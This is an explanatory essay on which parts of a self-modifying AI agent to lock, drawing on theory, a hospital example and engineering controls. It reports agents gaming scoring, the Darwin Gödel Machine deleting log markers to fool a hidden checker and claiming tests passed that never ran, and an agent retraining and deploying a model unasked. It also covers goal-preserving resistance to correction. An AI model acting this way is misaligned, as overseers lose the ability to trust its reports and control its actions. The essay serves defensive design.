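Verification is still possible in many cases. Rice noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". A checker can also reject every program it cannot verify, though it will then reject some good ones. And engineers can write a component so that it is easy to check. If the dose-limit check for one medicine depends only on 3,000 possible weights and 5,000 possible doses, a computer can try all 15 million combinations, with a time limit on each.

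Rice's theorem is also a weaker argument for locks than it may seem, because it applies equally to a checker outside the agent, which can't verify arbitrary programs either.

The theorem does help explain what a lock achieves. It may be very hard to determine whether a rewritten dose-limit check still blocks every overdose, because that depends on the program's behaviour. If the check is locked, the hospital can instead have a computer compare the file's text with yesterday's version, which takes an instant. A match does not guarantee the same behaviour, since an unchanged file can behave differently when something around it changes, as the dose-limit check did when an update renamed the weight field.

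### The Löbian obstacle

Another limit affects agents that insist on proof before they change themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It arises when such an agent considers a successor that reasons in the same way:

1. The agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe.
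2. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and also uses *T*.
3. It cannot foresee everything the faster version will do, so it needs a general argument: the new version will act only when *T* proves an action safe, and therefore its actions will be safe.
4. This argument assumes that whatever *T* proves about safety is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that *T* can already prove. If *T* could prove it for every statement, including 0 = 1, then *T* would prove that 0 = 1.
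6. The agent therefore cannot justify the assumption, and has to reject the new version even if it is perfectly safe.

The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, if *T* could prove that system reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own replacement, so the agent would lose some of its ability to reason with each rewrite.

*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either block obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever. Giving the agent more trust in its successors can cause this delay. For example, an agent might have to install a security update at some point. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will install the update, so it waits, and every later version does the same.

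A lock avoids the obstacle because, if every version must submit its actions to the same fixed verifier, no version has to prove that its successor's verifier is reliable. People still rely on the assumption in step 4, but they accept it from outside the AI, perhaps because mathematicians have used the formal system for decades without finding a contradiction. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, would prefer work that assumes some "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while letting the AI built on it become very powerful. The commenter thinks this might make good behaviour easier to prove.

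Researchers have also looked for solutions without a lock. An agent's properties "tile" if each version passes them on to the next, like a repeating pattern. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, though he did not show that the properties of such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, so the obstacle may be a problem for reasoning by proof and not for self-modification in general.

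### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design without locked software is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward *r* that the machine expects from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

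*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher tries out possible rewrites of the machine's code until it can prove, for one of them, that:

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present code)

The machine then makes the switch, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. If it kept its present code, it could still find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching is better must account for those later options. It must also account for every later change that the rewrite might lead to. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for another.

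This directly challenges the argument about evaluators. A Gödel machine can replace even its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber says it could not, for example, switch to a bogus function that offered huge rewards. In effect, the machine follows the realistic agent's rule, with the added requirement of proof.

Schmidhuber also shows how a lock might keep a machine slow. Earlier designs by Marcus Hutter had a fixed proof searcher. Their running time was theoretically close to the best possible as problems grew, but this ignored constant slowdowns that Schmidhuber puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could find and remove such a slowdown if it could prove that the change was useful, while a machine with a locked searcher could not.

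Even a Gödel machine has parts it cannot rewrite. Its hardware reserves some of the memory, including the clock and the area that holds outside inputs. Rewards arrive as inputs, so the machine cannot write itself a large reward, though it might act on the outside world to change the rewards it receives. Schmidhuber's claim that nothing is unmodifiable applies to the software.

The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. If a memory chip fails, a proof based on the hardware axioms no longer describes the actual machine, which is another form of the damaged repairer's problem. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should prove that statements hold with a certain probability. The machine would then need accurate information about how often each part fails. The axioms can also be incomplete. If a hospital's axioms rewarded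 prompt orders but left out the harm from overdoses, the machine might correctly prove that it should delete the dose-limit check.

Finally, the machine may find very few rewrites that it can prove useful. Schmidhuber agrees that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but replies that people often can't do better. He doesn't consider Rice's theorem a serious problem, because a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The Löbian obstacle may be more troublesome, since a rewritten machine would usually still rely on proofs from the same axioms. Small changes may avoid this obstacle, because a proof only has to show which of two options is better. Schmidhuber points out that it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief installation time. If the old and new versions rely on the same later proofs, the machine may be able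 to compare them without first showing that those proofs are sound.

### Agents that protect their own goals

A lock on a system's goals might be unnecessary if the system would protect them anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He reasons that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, a chess robot would resist a change that made it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Salib's argument that an AI may avoid improving itself relies on the same reasoning.

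Everitt and colleagues' results show that the drive is effective only in an agent that anticipates the effects of its self-modifications and judges them by its present goals, as the realistic agent does. The agent also needs goals definite enough to protect. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to acquire them. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a system that wants to play both chess and draughts has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and a utility function lets it do so. It is much less clear that a language model following a hospital's instructions has goals this definite.

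Even rational agents may accept changes to their goals in some situations. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes a system so short of money that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that accept modified goals to avoid destruction. The paper calls such situations rare and artificial.

A more serious problem is that a system would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specify the original utility function wrongly and try to change it, the realistic agent will resist. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, makes the same point about systems that are supposed to learn their values, since most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them. The problem is worse if the agent learns while it works, because its current values influence its actions and can repeatedly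 affect what it learns next. Locking a component avoids this problem, because authorised people can still change it.

A realistic agent may also remove parts that its designers want to keep. Everitt and colleagues give two examples. If learning would change the agent's utility function, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. If it has to explore by sometimes trying actions that don't look best, it may remove the exploration because exploring lowers expected utility. In the hospital, exploration might mean trying unfamiliar repairs in a test environment. A lock could be useful there to keep the agent learning.

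An agent that protects its goals may not protect every safeguard. Omohundro's argument gives the hospital no reason to expect the agent to keep the dose-limit check unless the agent's goals include the check's purpose.

### Locked goals and unlocked sensors

Locking a system's goal can still fail if the system changes how it perceives the world. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover this case, because their proof assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what it perceives. The realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might change the chessboard program so that it received a high reward without winning.

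Suppose, in the earlier example, that the hospital defines the agent's daily score as the number on a monitoring screen. The realistic agent calculates that it would score 10 by editing the monitor to show 1 every day and 8 by repairing the service. It therefore edits the monitor, although its utility function is the same as before.

Omohundro would reply that a rational system protects its measurements from corruption. That is true if its goal is to deliver the orders, since a false reading would make it worse at doing so, but a system whose goal is to get a certain reading can achieve it by falsifying the reading. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function can also take account of what the system does. Designers could therefore give a low value to any history in which it edited the monitor, but they would have to anticipate how it might do so, including indirectly.

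An agent can also change a sensor by accident. Suppose the dose-limit check is locked and reads each patient's weight in kilograms, but the agent may edit the program that supplies the weight. While fixing another fault, it changes the units to pounds. The check then reads a 20 kg child's weight as 44 kg, so a limit of 15 mg per kilogram allows 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The locked check would accept a 600 mg order, which is twice the safe limit.

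The same can happen to a concept, the way a system sorts things into categories. Imagine that doctors type orders as free text and a small machine-learning model identifies the medicine. If the agent retrains that model and it starts to confuse two medicines with similar names, the check will apply the wrong limit, even though nobody has edited the list of limits.

It is often better to test the whole path than to lock the inputs and the definitions as well, because the weight depends on a database, an order form and the scales on the ward, which would then need locks too. The hospital could have a locked test enter an order of 310 mg for a 20 kg child through the doctors' order form and confirm that the service rejects it. After the change of units the service would accept that order, so the test would expose the fault without a lock on every program in between. The check itself could also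 refuse weights that are implausible for the patient's age, such as 44 kg for a child of five.

These responses weaken the objection but don't remove it. The hospital can lock a component and still be unsure of its effect, because the effect depends on parts of the world that nobody can lock.

### Systems that act on test results

The hospital's agent relies on tests and doesn't prove anything about itself. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for systems like this, because they never need to prove that their successors are reliable. Rice's theorem is still relevant, but only as a warning not to expect any automatic checker to handle every possible program.

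The Gödel machine is a much weaker argument against locks for systems that rely on tests instead of proofs. Schmidhuber could let it rewrite any software because each rewrite required a proof that accounted for every later change. Passing a test does not provide that assurance, so each accepted change carries some risk of error, and the risk accumulates over many changes.

The argument about evaluators becomes stronger, because it no longer depends on what the agent wants. If a search keeps whichever version scores highest, and one version has happened to inflate its own score, the search will keep that version even if the edit was random. The three kinds of agent then correspond to three ways of running an acceptance gate:

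- A hedonistic gate judges a new version by the tests that come with it. Many software projects store their tests beside the code, so this can happen by default.
- An ignorant gate uses the original tests but looks only at what the new version does now, and not at how it will change itself later.
- A realistic gate uses the original tests and also covers the changes that the new version goes on to make.

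A gate of the first kind has little value. Agents have bypassed tests they could see, despite being told not to, and an agent that supplies its own tests doesn't need to bypass them.

The second kind is common in research on self-improving agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, examines coding agents that edit their own code, as hyperagents do. Such systems usually favour versions that do well on a programming benchmark, on the assumption that good programmers will also produce good successors. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score did not match its potential for further self-improvement. They are concerned that promising versions get overlooked, but a gate that tests only current performance could also accept a version that works well now and later damages itself.

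For the third kind of gate, the hospital could run a new version through several weeks of practice faults in a test environment, including faults in the agent itself, and then apply the original tests to the agent, including any changes it had made to itself. Schmidhuber describes a similar, older method, the success-story algorithm, which his group used in practical learning systems. At intervals, the algorithm undid any of a system's changes to itself that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. It measured reward up to the time of the check, so each change was also judged by the later changes it had made possible. However, the system influenced when the checks took place. A hospital that copied the method should set the timetable outside the agent's control, so that a faulty agent cannot delay its own evaluation.

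A damaged repairer is as much of a problem with tests as with proofs, because something has to run the tests and read the results. The objection about sensors also applies in full, since a test result is a measurement. Omohundro's argument is the hardest to assess. It may describe future systems well, but a hospital that doesn't know its agent's goals cannot rely on the agent to protect a safeguard.

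For a system that acts on test results, the theory therefore supports locking the acceptance gate, the measurements the gate depends on most directly, and the means of restoring a healthy version. It gives no general reason to lock everything else. Schmidhuber's point about the disadvantage of fixed parts still applies to the locked components, because any error in them remains until a person corrects it.

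## Choosing which components to lock

A hospital that decides to lock its acceptance gate still has to decide, part by part, what else its agent may edit. Engineers who build self-modifying agents use a short rule that the agent may edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes a research agent he built around this rule, which he credits to a July 2026 blog post by Lilian Weng. Ganesan, an independent researcher, tested the system alone over about a week in October and did not repeat any experiment, so his report is useful mainly as a detailed record of one attempt to apply the rule.

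### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

The Infinity Machine works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given job. In each attempt, one AI agent spends up to about an hour in an isolated environment writing and running its own search code. The system set four records on catalogued open problems in quantum information for about $180 in model usage.

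Ganesan divides the software into a fixed "kernel" and an editable "genome". The kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the acceptance gate, the spending limits, and an archive of earlier versions for rollback. The genome holds the agents' prompts and tools, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure a separate "meta agent" uses to propose changes. The system may therefore rewrite how it looks for improvements, but not how the kernel evaluates them. The kernel records the agents' tool calls itself instead of relying on their reports. If a problem has hidden data, the agents see only a public score, but only the score on the hidden data counts.

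The gate applies four tests to each proposed change:

1. The change may affect at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must stay identical to the last byte.
2. The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which the gate holds out as a check.
3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the present one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

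The fourth test delays the most successful changes because a sudden large gain may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. Even if the gain is real, it is self-improvement that people should know about.

So far the gate has tested one change that the system wrote for itself. After 16 runs, the system added four lessons from the agents' notes to its playbook, such as avoiding search methods that earlier runs had already tried. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. However, the cost rose 2.02 times, from $2.72 to $5.50, so the gate rejected the playbook. The rejection probably sacrificed little, because the gain of 0.017 is well within the 0.03 allowed for noise. The held-out tasks could not have shown an improvement, since the old version already had a perfect score on them.

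All the records therefore came from the original genome, and Ganesan says he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. The gate's thresholds are reasonable, but nobody has seriously tested them, because no harmful change has reached the gate.

### Locked scores that were wrong

No agent edited a scoring program, but agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, usually within a single round:

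- One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds 10-digit numbers, measured by its number of parameters. Agents rewrote four of the five parameters as constants in the code and reported a network with one parameter.
- In a search for a large quantum code, the formula for partial credit gave 0.81 to an invalid code of size 25 and only 0.80 to a valid one of size 24. An agent submitted the invalid code.
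- Agents searching telescope data for planets claimed credit for dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%. A star can't lose more than 100% of its light, so these were instrument glitches.
- After Ganesan tightened the planet-search rules, an agent noticed that two kinds of event still had no limit on credit, and submitted 240 of one and 39 of the other.

In two of these cases, the agents described the loophole in their notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so he recommends reading the notes. He says the most effective fixes were keeping some data hidden and testing each scoring program on known right and wrong answers, not giving the agents better instructions.

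The most instructive error came when Ganesan let agents choose a problem and write the scoring program. This goes against the selection rule, so he added three safeguards: the kernel ran the program on cases with known results, a second agent tried to fool the program, and another agent checked the final answer without seeing the program.

In one such run, the problem was to find a sorting network for 31 inputs, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 items in order. The smallest known network used 180 comparisons. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

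None of the safeguards caught this mistake. The kernel checked that the program counted comparisons correctly, but not that a better network scored higher. The second agent assumed that the range ran in the intended direction and calculated 0.545 for the record. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 disagreed but did not work out why. The mistake did no damage, because the search found no network with fewer than 180 comparisons. If it had, the system would have treated the new record as a worse result and left it out of the report. Ganesan had earlier made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, though he caught it before any agent started work.

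A lock would have preserved the reversed score, so the hospital should test its gate before locking it. It should run the gate on a healthy version of the service and on several deliberately damaged ones, including one without the dose-limit check, and confirm that the healthy version scores highest.

### A hidden check that relied on editable markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent that hyperagents later extended, defeated a check it could not see. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, the model reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers then gave the system the task of reducing these false reports.

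To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to its log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that invented a call tended to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking function looked for them. Each new version of the agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it made no false reports, and could then earn a second by using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks. The researchers hid the checking function from the agent because agents had gamed the score more often when they could read the function.

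Over 150 rounds, one version honestly reached a score of 1.67, in a line of versions that had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes but still made false reports. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the hidden function had no markers to detect. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the team caught the trick because the system records every change.

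Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". The edit also replaced the markers with a tidier log format, so it may have begun as an ordinary clean-up that happened to raise the score. The search would have favoured it either way. Under the selection rule, the code that added the markers belonged with the checking function, because removing it changed the grade. The Infinity Machine avoids this weakness because its kernel records tool calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring something similar, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

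### A model that nobody had ruled in or out

Sometimes an agent changes a component that its designers never considered. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reported such a case in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In the experiment, one language model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly.

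The agent decided that the shared model was at fault, so it retrained the model and deployed the new version. This also replaced the model that future copies of the agent would run on. Nobody had told the agent to train or deploy a model, though the researchers had given it access to everything it needed.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the model and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they sometimes failed to finish replacing the model. Irregular also showed that a model retrained this way could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, and could stop refusing something it had been trained to refuse. Those changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

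This was a controlled experiment with unusually broad access, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this in real companies. But it shows that an instruction to fix a fault can leave the agent entirely free to choose what to change. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether the agent may modify the model at all and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

The selection rule only helps with components that somebody thinks to classify, so it would not have settled this case in advance. A safer default is to list what the agent may edit and lock everything else. The Infinity Machine's gate does this by rejecting any change outside the genome. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the guide to the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, recommends a similar check. Developers mark the block of code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and should verify that everything outside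 the block is unchanged.

### Questions to ask about each part

The rule also needs to cover more than grades. The hospital's dose-limit check has no effect on the agent's score unless somebody writes a test for it, but patients need it. The Infinity Machine's spending limits don't affect its scores either, and Ganesan put them in the kernel all the same. The hospital can ask five questions about each part, in this order:

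1. Would changing it affect how anyone judges, records, stops or undoes the agent's work? If so, lock it.
2. Does it protect people from a wrong repair? If so, lock it.
3. Does a locked part depend on it? If so, lock it too, or make sure that changing it can't defeat the locked part.
4. Could a bad change do harm that the gate would miss or that rollback could not undo? If so, require a person's approval.
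5. If none of these applies, let the agent edit it within tested limits.

The agent will have legitimate reasons to change some parts that the hospital needs to lock. The hospital can often split such a part in two and lock only one piece. For example, the agent can write extra tests for its own use but can't change the ones that decide acceptance. It can also choose a time limit within a range that it can't change.

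### The main candidates

The objective is the strongest candidate for locking, because every test is meant to measure it. The hospital's objective is its reference specification. If the agent could change the limit for orders from five seconds to fifty, it could make the timeouts acceptable without repairing anything. The lock should also cover any formula that turns the specification into a score, including whether a higher or lower score is better.

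An evaluator includes more than its test files. The hospital's gate also relies on an 8-point margin for the practice faults, a required 59 clean runs for certain intermittent faults, and the saved scores of the last healthy version. Changing any of these could change a verdict. Agents must not be able to read or change the hidden tests, and the Infinity Machine leaves hidden data out of the environment where its agents work. But an agent that can't see why a repair failed will find it harder to correct, so the hospital should leave some tests visible.

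An agent that can widen its own permissions can undo all the other locks, and it may have an innocent reason to try. When a repair stops with an "access denied" message, the quickest fix is to grant the access. Permissions here include the accounts and passwords the agent can use, and the right to start other agents, since a new agent might not have the same restrictions.

People rely on logs to find out about everything else in the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's record of changes let people discover the missing markers, while its model reported tests that had never run. A program outside the agent's control should therefore log what the agent does. A full disk could give the agent a good reason to delete old entries, so the hospital should have them moved to other storage before the disk fills.

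The functions that stop the agent or restore an earlier version can also look like faults to it. Suppose a monitor halts any repair that takes longer than ten minutes, and a sound repair needs twelve. The agent might conclude that the monitor is the problem and switch it off. Saved versions of the service are large and rarely used, so an agent looking for disk space might well delete them first.

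The update channel is the route by which new software and models reach the live service. If the agent can use it, the agent can get around a lock without touching the locked file, by putting an altered copy in the next update. In Irregular's experiment, the retrained model would have affected nobody if the agent had not also been able to deploy it. The hospital can let its agent prepare updates but have people release them.

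Finally, the repair loop's own limits need to be locked because the agent has most reason to raise them when its repairs are failing. These limits include the maximum of three restarts an hour, the maximum of two copies out of use at once, and the number of attempts before the agent must call a person. Ganesan introduced a spending limit for each run after a single run cost $7.15 and brought the total for a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. The kernel now checks the limit before every call to the model.

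### What a locked part depends on

A locked component can stop working because of a change somewhere else, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's checking function did. Suppose the hospital locks only the file that contains the dose-limit check. An ordinary repair to any of four other parts could still defeat it:

| Part | Repair that defeats the check | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| List of maximum doses | Restores an old copy with limits that are too high | Lock the list |
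| Program that supplies patients' weights | Changes kilograms to pounds | Test the whole path with a locked overdose order |
| Application code | Skips the check to save time | Have the pharmacy refuse orders that the check has not approved |
| Time limit for the check's reply | Makes it so short that the check never answers in time | Hold the order if no answer arrives |

Locking works well for the list of maximum doses because the list is small and pharmacists should approve every change to it anyway. The application code is much larger and changes often, so locking it would stop many useful repairs. A better approach for the code is to design the service so that an order can't go through without the check. The agent can still break the service, but only in a way that staff will notice at once and that doesn't cause an overdose.

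To find the dependencies, the hospital can list what each locked part reads, what starts it and what acts on its result, then do the same for each listed item the agent can edit. It can stop at anything the agent can't change, or anything whose failure would block orders or fail a locked test. Otherwise the list would soon include the operating system, the network and the clock. Some of those may matter. For example, if the agent can edit the timetable that starts the program that gives it practice faults every night, it could stop that program from running.

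Two components can also share a dependency. If the agent runs on the same language model that helps the gate judge repairs, replacing that model changes both the agent and its judge. Irregular's agent could have caused this problem in a company that used one model for everything. The hospital should give the judge its own fixed version of the model.

The list will probably miss something, so the hospital should also damage each editable part in a test environment. After each change, it can send an overdose order and check whether the order reaches the pharmacy.

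### Sorting the hospital's parts

In the table below, "approval" means the agent prepares a change and a person approves it before the system applies it. If a component is locked, the agent can only report a problem with it.

| Part | Status | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies of the service | Editable | Within the caps on restarts and failover |
| Server settings | Editable | Within ranges that engineers have tested |
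| Agent's notes on past faults | Editable | The hospital keeps measuring the agent's capability |
| Agent's own extra tests | Editable | They don't count towards acceptance |
| Application code | Approval | A rewrite can change behaviour that the tests miss |
| Emergency order form | Approval | Mistakes may stay hidden until an emergency |
| Agent's prompts and diagnostic tools | Approval | They affect every later repair |
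| Model that sorts faults | Approval | Retraining can alter answers that used to be right |
| Choice of language model | Approval | People can approve named models and hosts in advance |
| Language model's parameters | Locked | Retraining could change the agent in ways that are hard to test |
| Reference specification | Locked | It defines success |
| Acceptance gate and its tests | Locked | They grade the agent |
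| Dose-limit check and list of maximum doses | Locked | They protect patients |
| Agent's permissions | Locked | They control access to everything else |
| Logs and stored orders | Locked | Programs may add entries but not alter or delete them |
| Stop command and saved versions | Locked | People need them when the agent fails |
| Update channel | Locked | It could replace any other locked part |
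| Repair limits | Locked | They matter most when repairs are failing |

The agent can still roll back last week's update, because the update channel can let it restore an approved version without letting it publish a new one.

### The cost of locking too much

Every lock prevents some good repairs, including one this hospital has already needed. When the weight field was renamed, the correct repair was to make the dose-limit check read the new name, and the lock now prevents the agent from doing that. The agent can still roll back the update that renamed the field, but if that update also contains an urgent security fix, orders that depend on weight have to wait for an engineer to correct the check. If the hospital handles 2,000 orders a day, a fifth of them depend on weight, and the correction takes 45 minutes, then 2,000 × 0.2 × 45/1,440 ≈ 13 orders are held up. A pharmacist could review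 that many by hand, and the delay is reasonable given that the lock keeps the agent from changing the check.

Locking the server settings would be much harder to justify. Suppose the agent corrects 40 faults a month by changing settings and takes two minutes each time, while an engineer on call would take 30. A lock would add 40 × 28 = 1,120 minutes of disruption a month, or nearly 19 hours. It would add little safety, because the tested ranges already exclude dangerous values. Requiring approval for each change would not help much either. An engineer who gets 40 routine requests a month, many at night, may start to approve them without reading them, and may then do the same with a request to rewrite the application code.

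The Infinity Machine's kernel gave each agent a named search strategy, such as making one safe improvement or replacing the core method. Ganesan had written the standard strategies for optimisation problems, and most suited mathematics badly. In the first 16 runs, one strategy averaged a reward of 0.4 over five attempts, while the others earned nothing in the remaining 11. When the starting solution was already a record, agents told to be cautious returned it unchanged.

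The system could not improve its search strategies because they were in the kernel. Ganesan replaced them by hand, and the first mathematics session with the new ones set one of the four quantum records. He ran no controlled comparison, so the new strategies may not fully explain the record. But by his own rule they belonged in the genome, because an agent has good reason to change its search strategy and can raise its grade that way only by finding better solutions. He now plans to let the meta agent propose strategies through the gate.

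Faults in the kernel also had to wait for him. The results of the first 16 runs never reached the system's memory because two kernel programs did not search all the right locations. The agents could at least report problems with the software they were given, and two of them reported that a checking program supplied with their task crashed because it still contained placeholders. The hospital's agent needs a similar way to report a fault in a locked part to someone on call who has the authority to change that part. If the only person allowed to correct the dose-limit check works office hours, a fault on Friday night could hold up weight-based orders until Monday.

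## Enforcing a lock and changing a locked component

The hospital's list of parts that its agent may not change prevents nothing by itself, because an agent with write access can edit a file even if its instructions forbid it. Enforcing the list means making those edits fail. Authorised people must still be able to edit the locked parts, since one of them, such as the dose-limit check, may turn out to be wrong.

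### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a standard for enforcing this kind of lock. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so Anderson's panel assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to run any program. A repair agent may not be hostile, but it also runs its own programs inside the system, where an outer barrier can't stop it.

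Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a table, and part of the hospital's might look like this:

| Program | Application code | Dose-limit check | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Read | Read, add entries |
| Ordering service | Run | Run | Add entries |
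| Release service | Replace after approval | Replace after approval | Add entries |

The mechanism that enforces the table has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can give itself any permission.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
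3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson tested a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

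The hospital could make the same mistake with a backup program. Suppose file permissions stop the agent from editing the dose-limit check, but the backup program has full access and restores any file on request. The agent could put an altered check into a backup and ask the program to restore it. The hospital must then either restrict what the program will restore or treat the program as part of the lock.

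A failed attempt to break a lock is weak evidence that the lock is sound. Anderson pointed out that testers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. He also assumed that the hardware works, the building is secure and the system knows who is making each request, so the reference monitor isn't responsible for these things. If the agent finds a pharmacist's password in a log file and logs in with it, the monitor can work correctly and still give the agent the pharmacist's permissions.

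### Read-only memory and signed start-up

Read-only memory is the most direct way to make a component tamper-proof. The manufacturer fixes its contents, and no software can rewrite them, even software that controls the operating system. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that firmware, the software built into hardware devices, is often permanent. However, other software may still be able to bypass a component stored in read-only memory. For example, a permanent dose-limit check would not protect patients if the ordering service could send orders without going through it. Any errors in read-only memory are also permanent, so designers often put only a small program there and use it to check everything else.

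That small program can check digital signatures. A developer computes a hash of an approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file. A computer then starts up in stages:

1. The permanent program runs first and keeps the main processor waiting.
2. It computes the hash of the next program and checks the signature.
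3. If the signature is valid, it lets that program run, and that program checks the one after it.
4. If the signature is not valid, it stops the start-up or loads a saved copy.

The program at the beginning of this chain is called a root of trust. Regenscheid (2017) explains in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* that a system has to trust it because nothing can detect its misbehaviour. The document is the draft of NIST Special Publication 800-193, which NIST issued in final form in May 2018. Manufacturers can allow changes to a root of trust if the device verifies each one first.

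Signed start-up prevents an altered program from surviving a restart. It does not detect a change to a program that is already running in memory, so a server that restarts twice a year gets only two checks a year. The hospital can use a program the agent can't reach to repeat the check while the service is running. A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is correct. The settings a program reads may have no signature, and Regenscheid recommends at least checking that new values have a valid format and range.

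Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. A device can recover if its list of accepted keys can be replaced, but an attacker could then tamper with the list. Old versions of a program are also a risk, because their signatures remain valid after people discover flaws in them. Regenscheid therefore requires devices to block unauthorised returns to versions with known weaknesses. The hospital could keep a locked minimum version number for the dose-limit check and raise it after each safety fix.

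### Separate processes and credentials

An operating system gives each running program its own memory and each account its own permissions, so the hospital can run the dose-limit check under an account that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. The check receives an order and returns a signed approval, and the pharmacy refuses any order without one. Even if the agent rewrote the whole application, it couldn't forge an approval.

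*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a review of self-improving robots, recommends a similar separation. The program that develops a change should have only the files, tools, network access and control over movement that its current experiment requires. A separately controlled deployment service should keep the emergency stops, the limits on the robot's workspace, the safety-critical calibration and the authority to approve a release.

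Separation fails if the agent can get a more powerful program to act for it. For example, a release service that installs whatever it finds in a shared folder would install the agent's files too. The service must check that each file was approved from an account the agent can't use. Passwords for those accounts must also stay out of the settings files and logs that the agent reads.

Blocking an agent from changing a component doesn't stop it from reading that component. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that teach robots new tasks. Each agent worked in one isolated environment, and a judge in another graded its finished program on starting positions the agent had never seen. Agents still found ways around the separation, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

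### A simple controller that can take over

Some components, such as a robot controller that learns from practice, are too complex to verify but must keep changing to be useful. Engineers can let such a component change freely if a simple, verified controller is ready to take over from it. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, the complex controller does the ordinary work and a switch decides which controller is in charge, so only the switch and the simple controller need locks.

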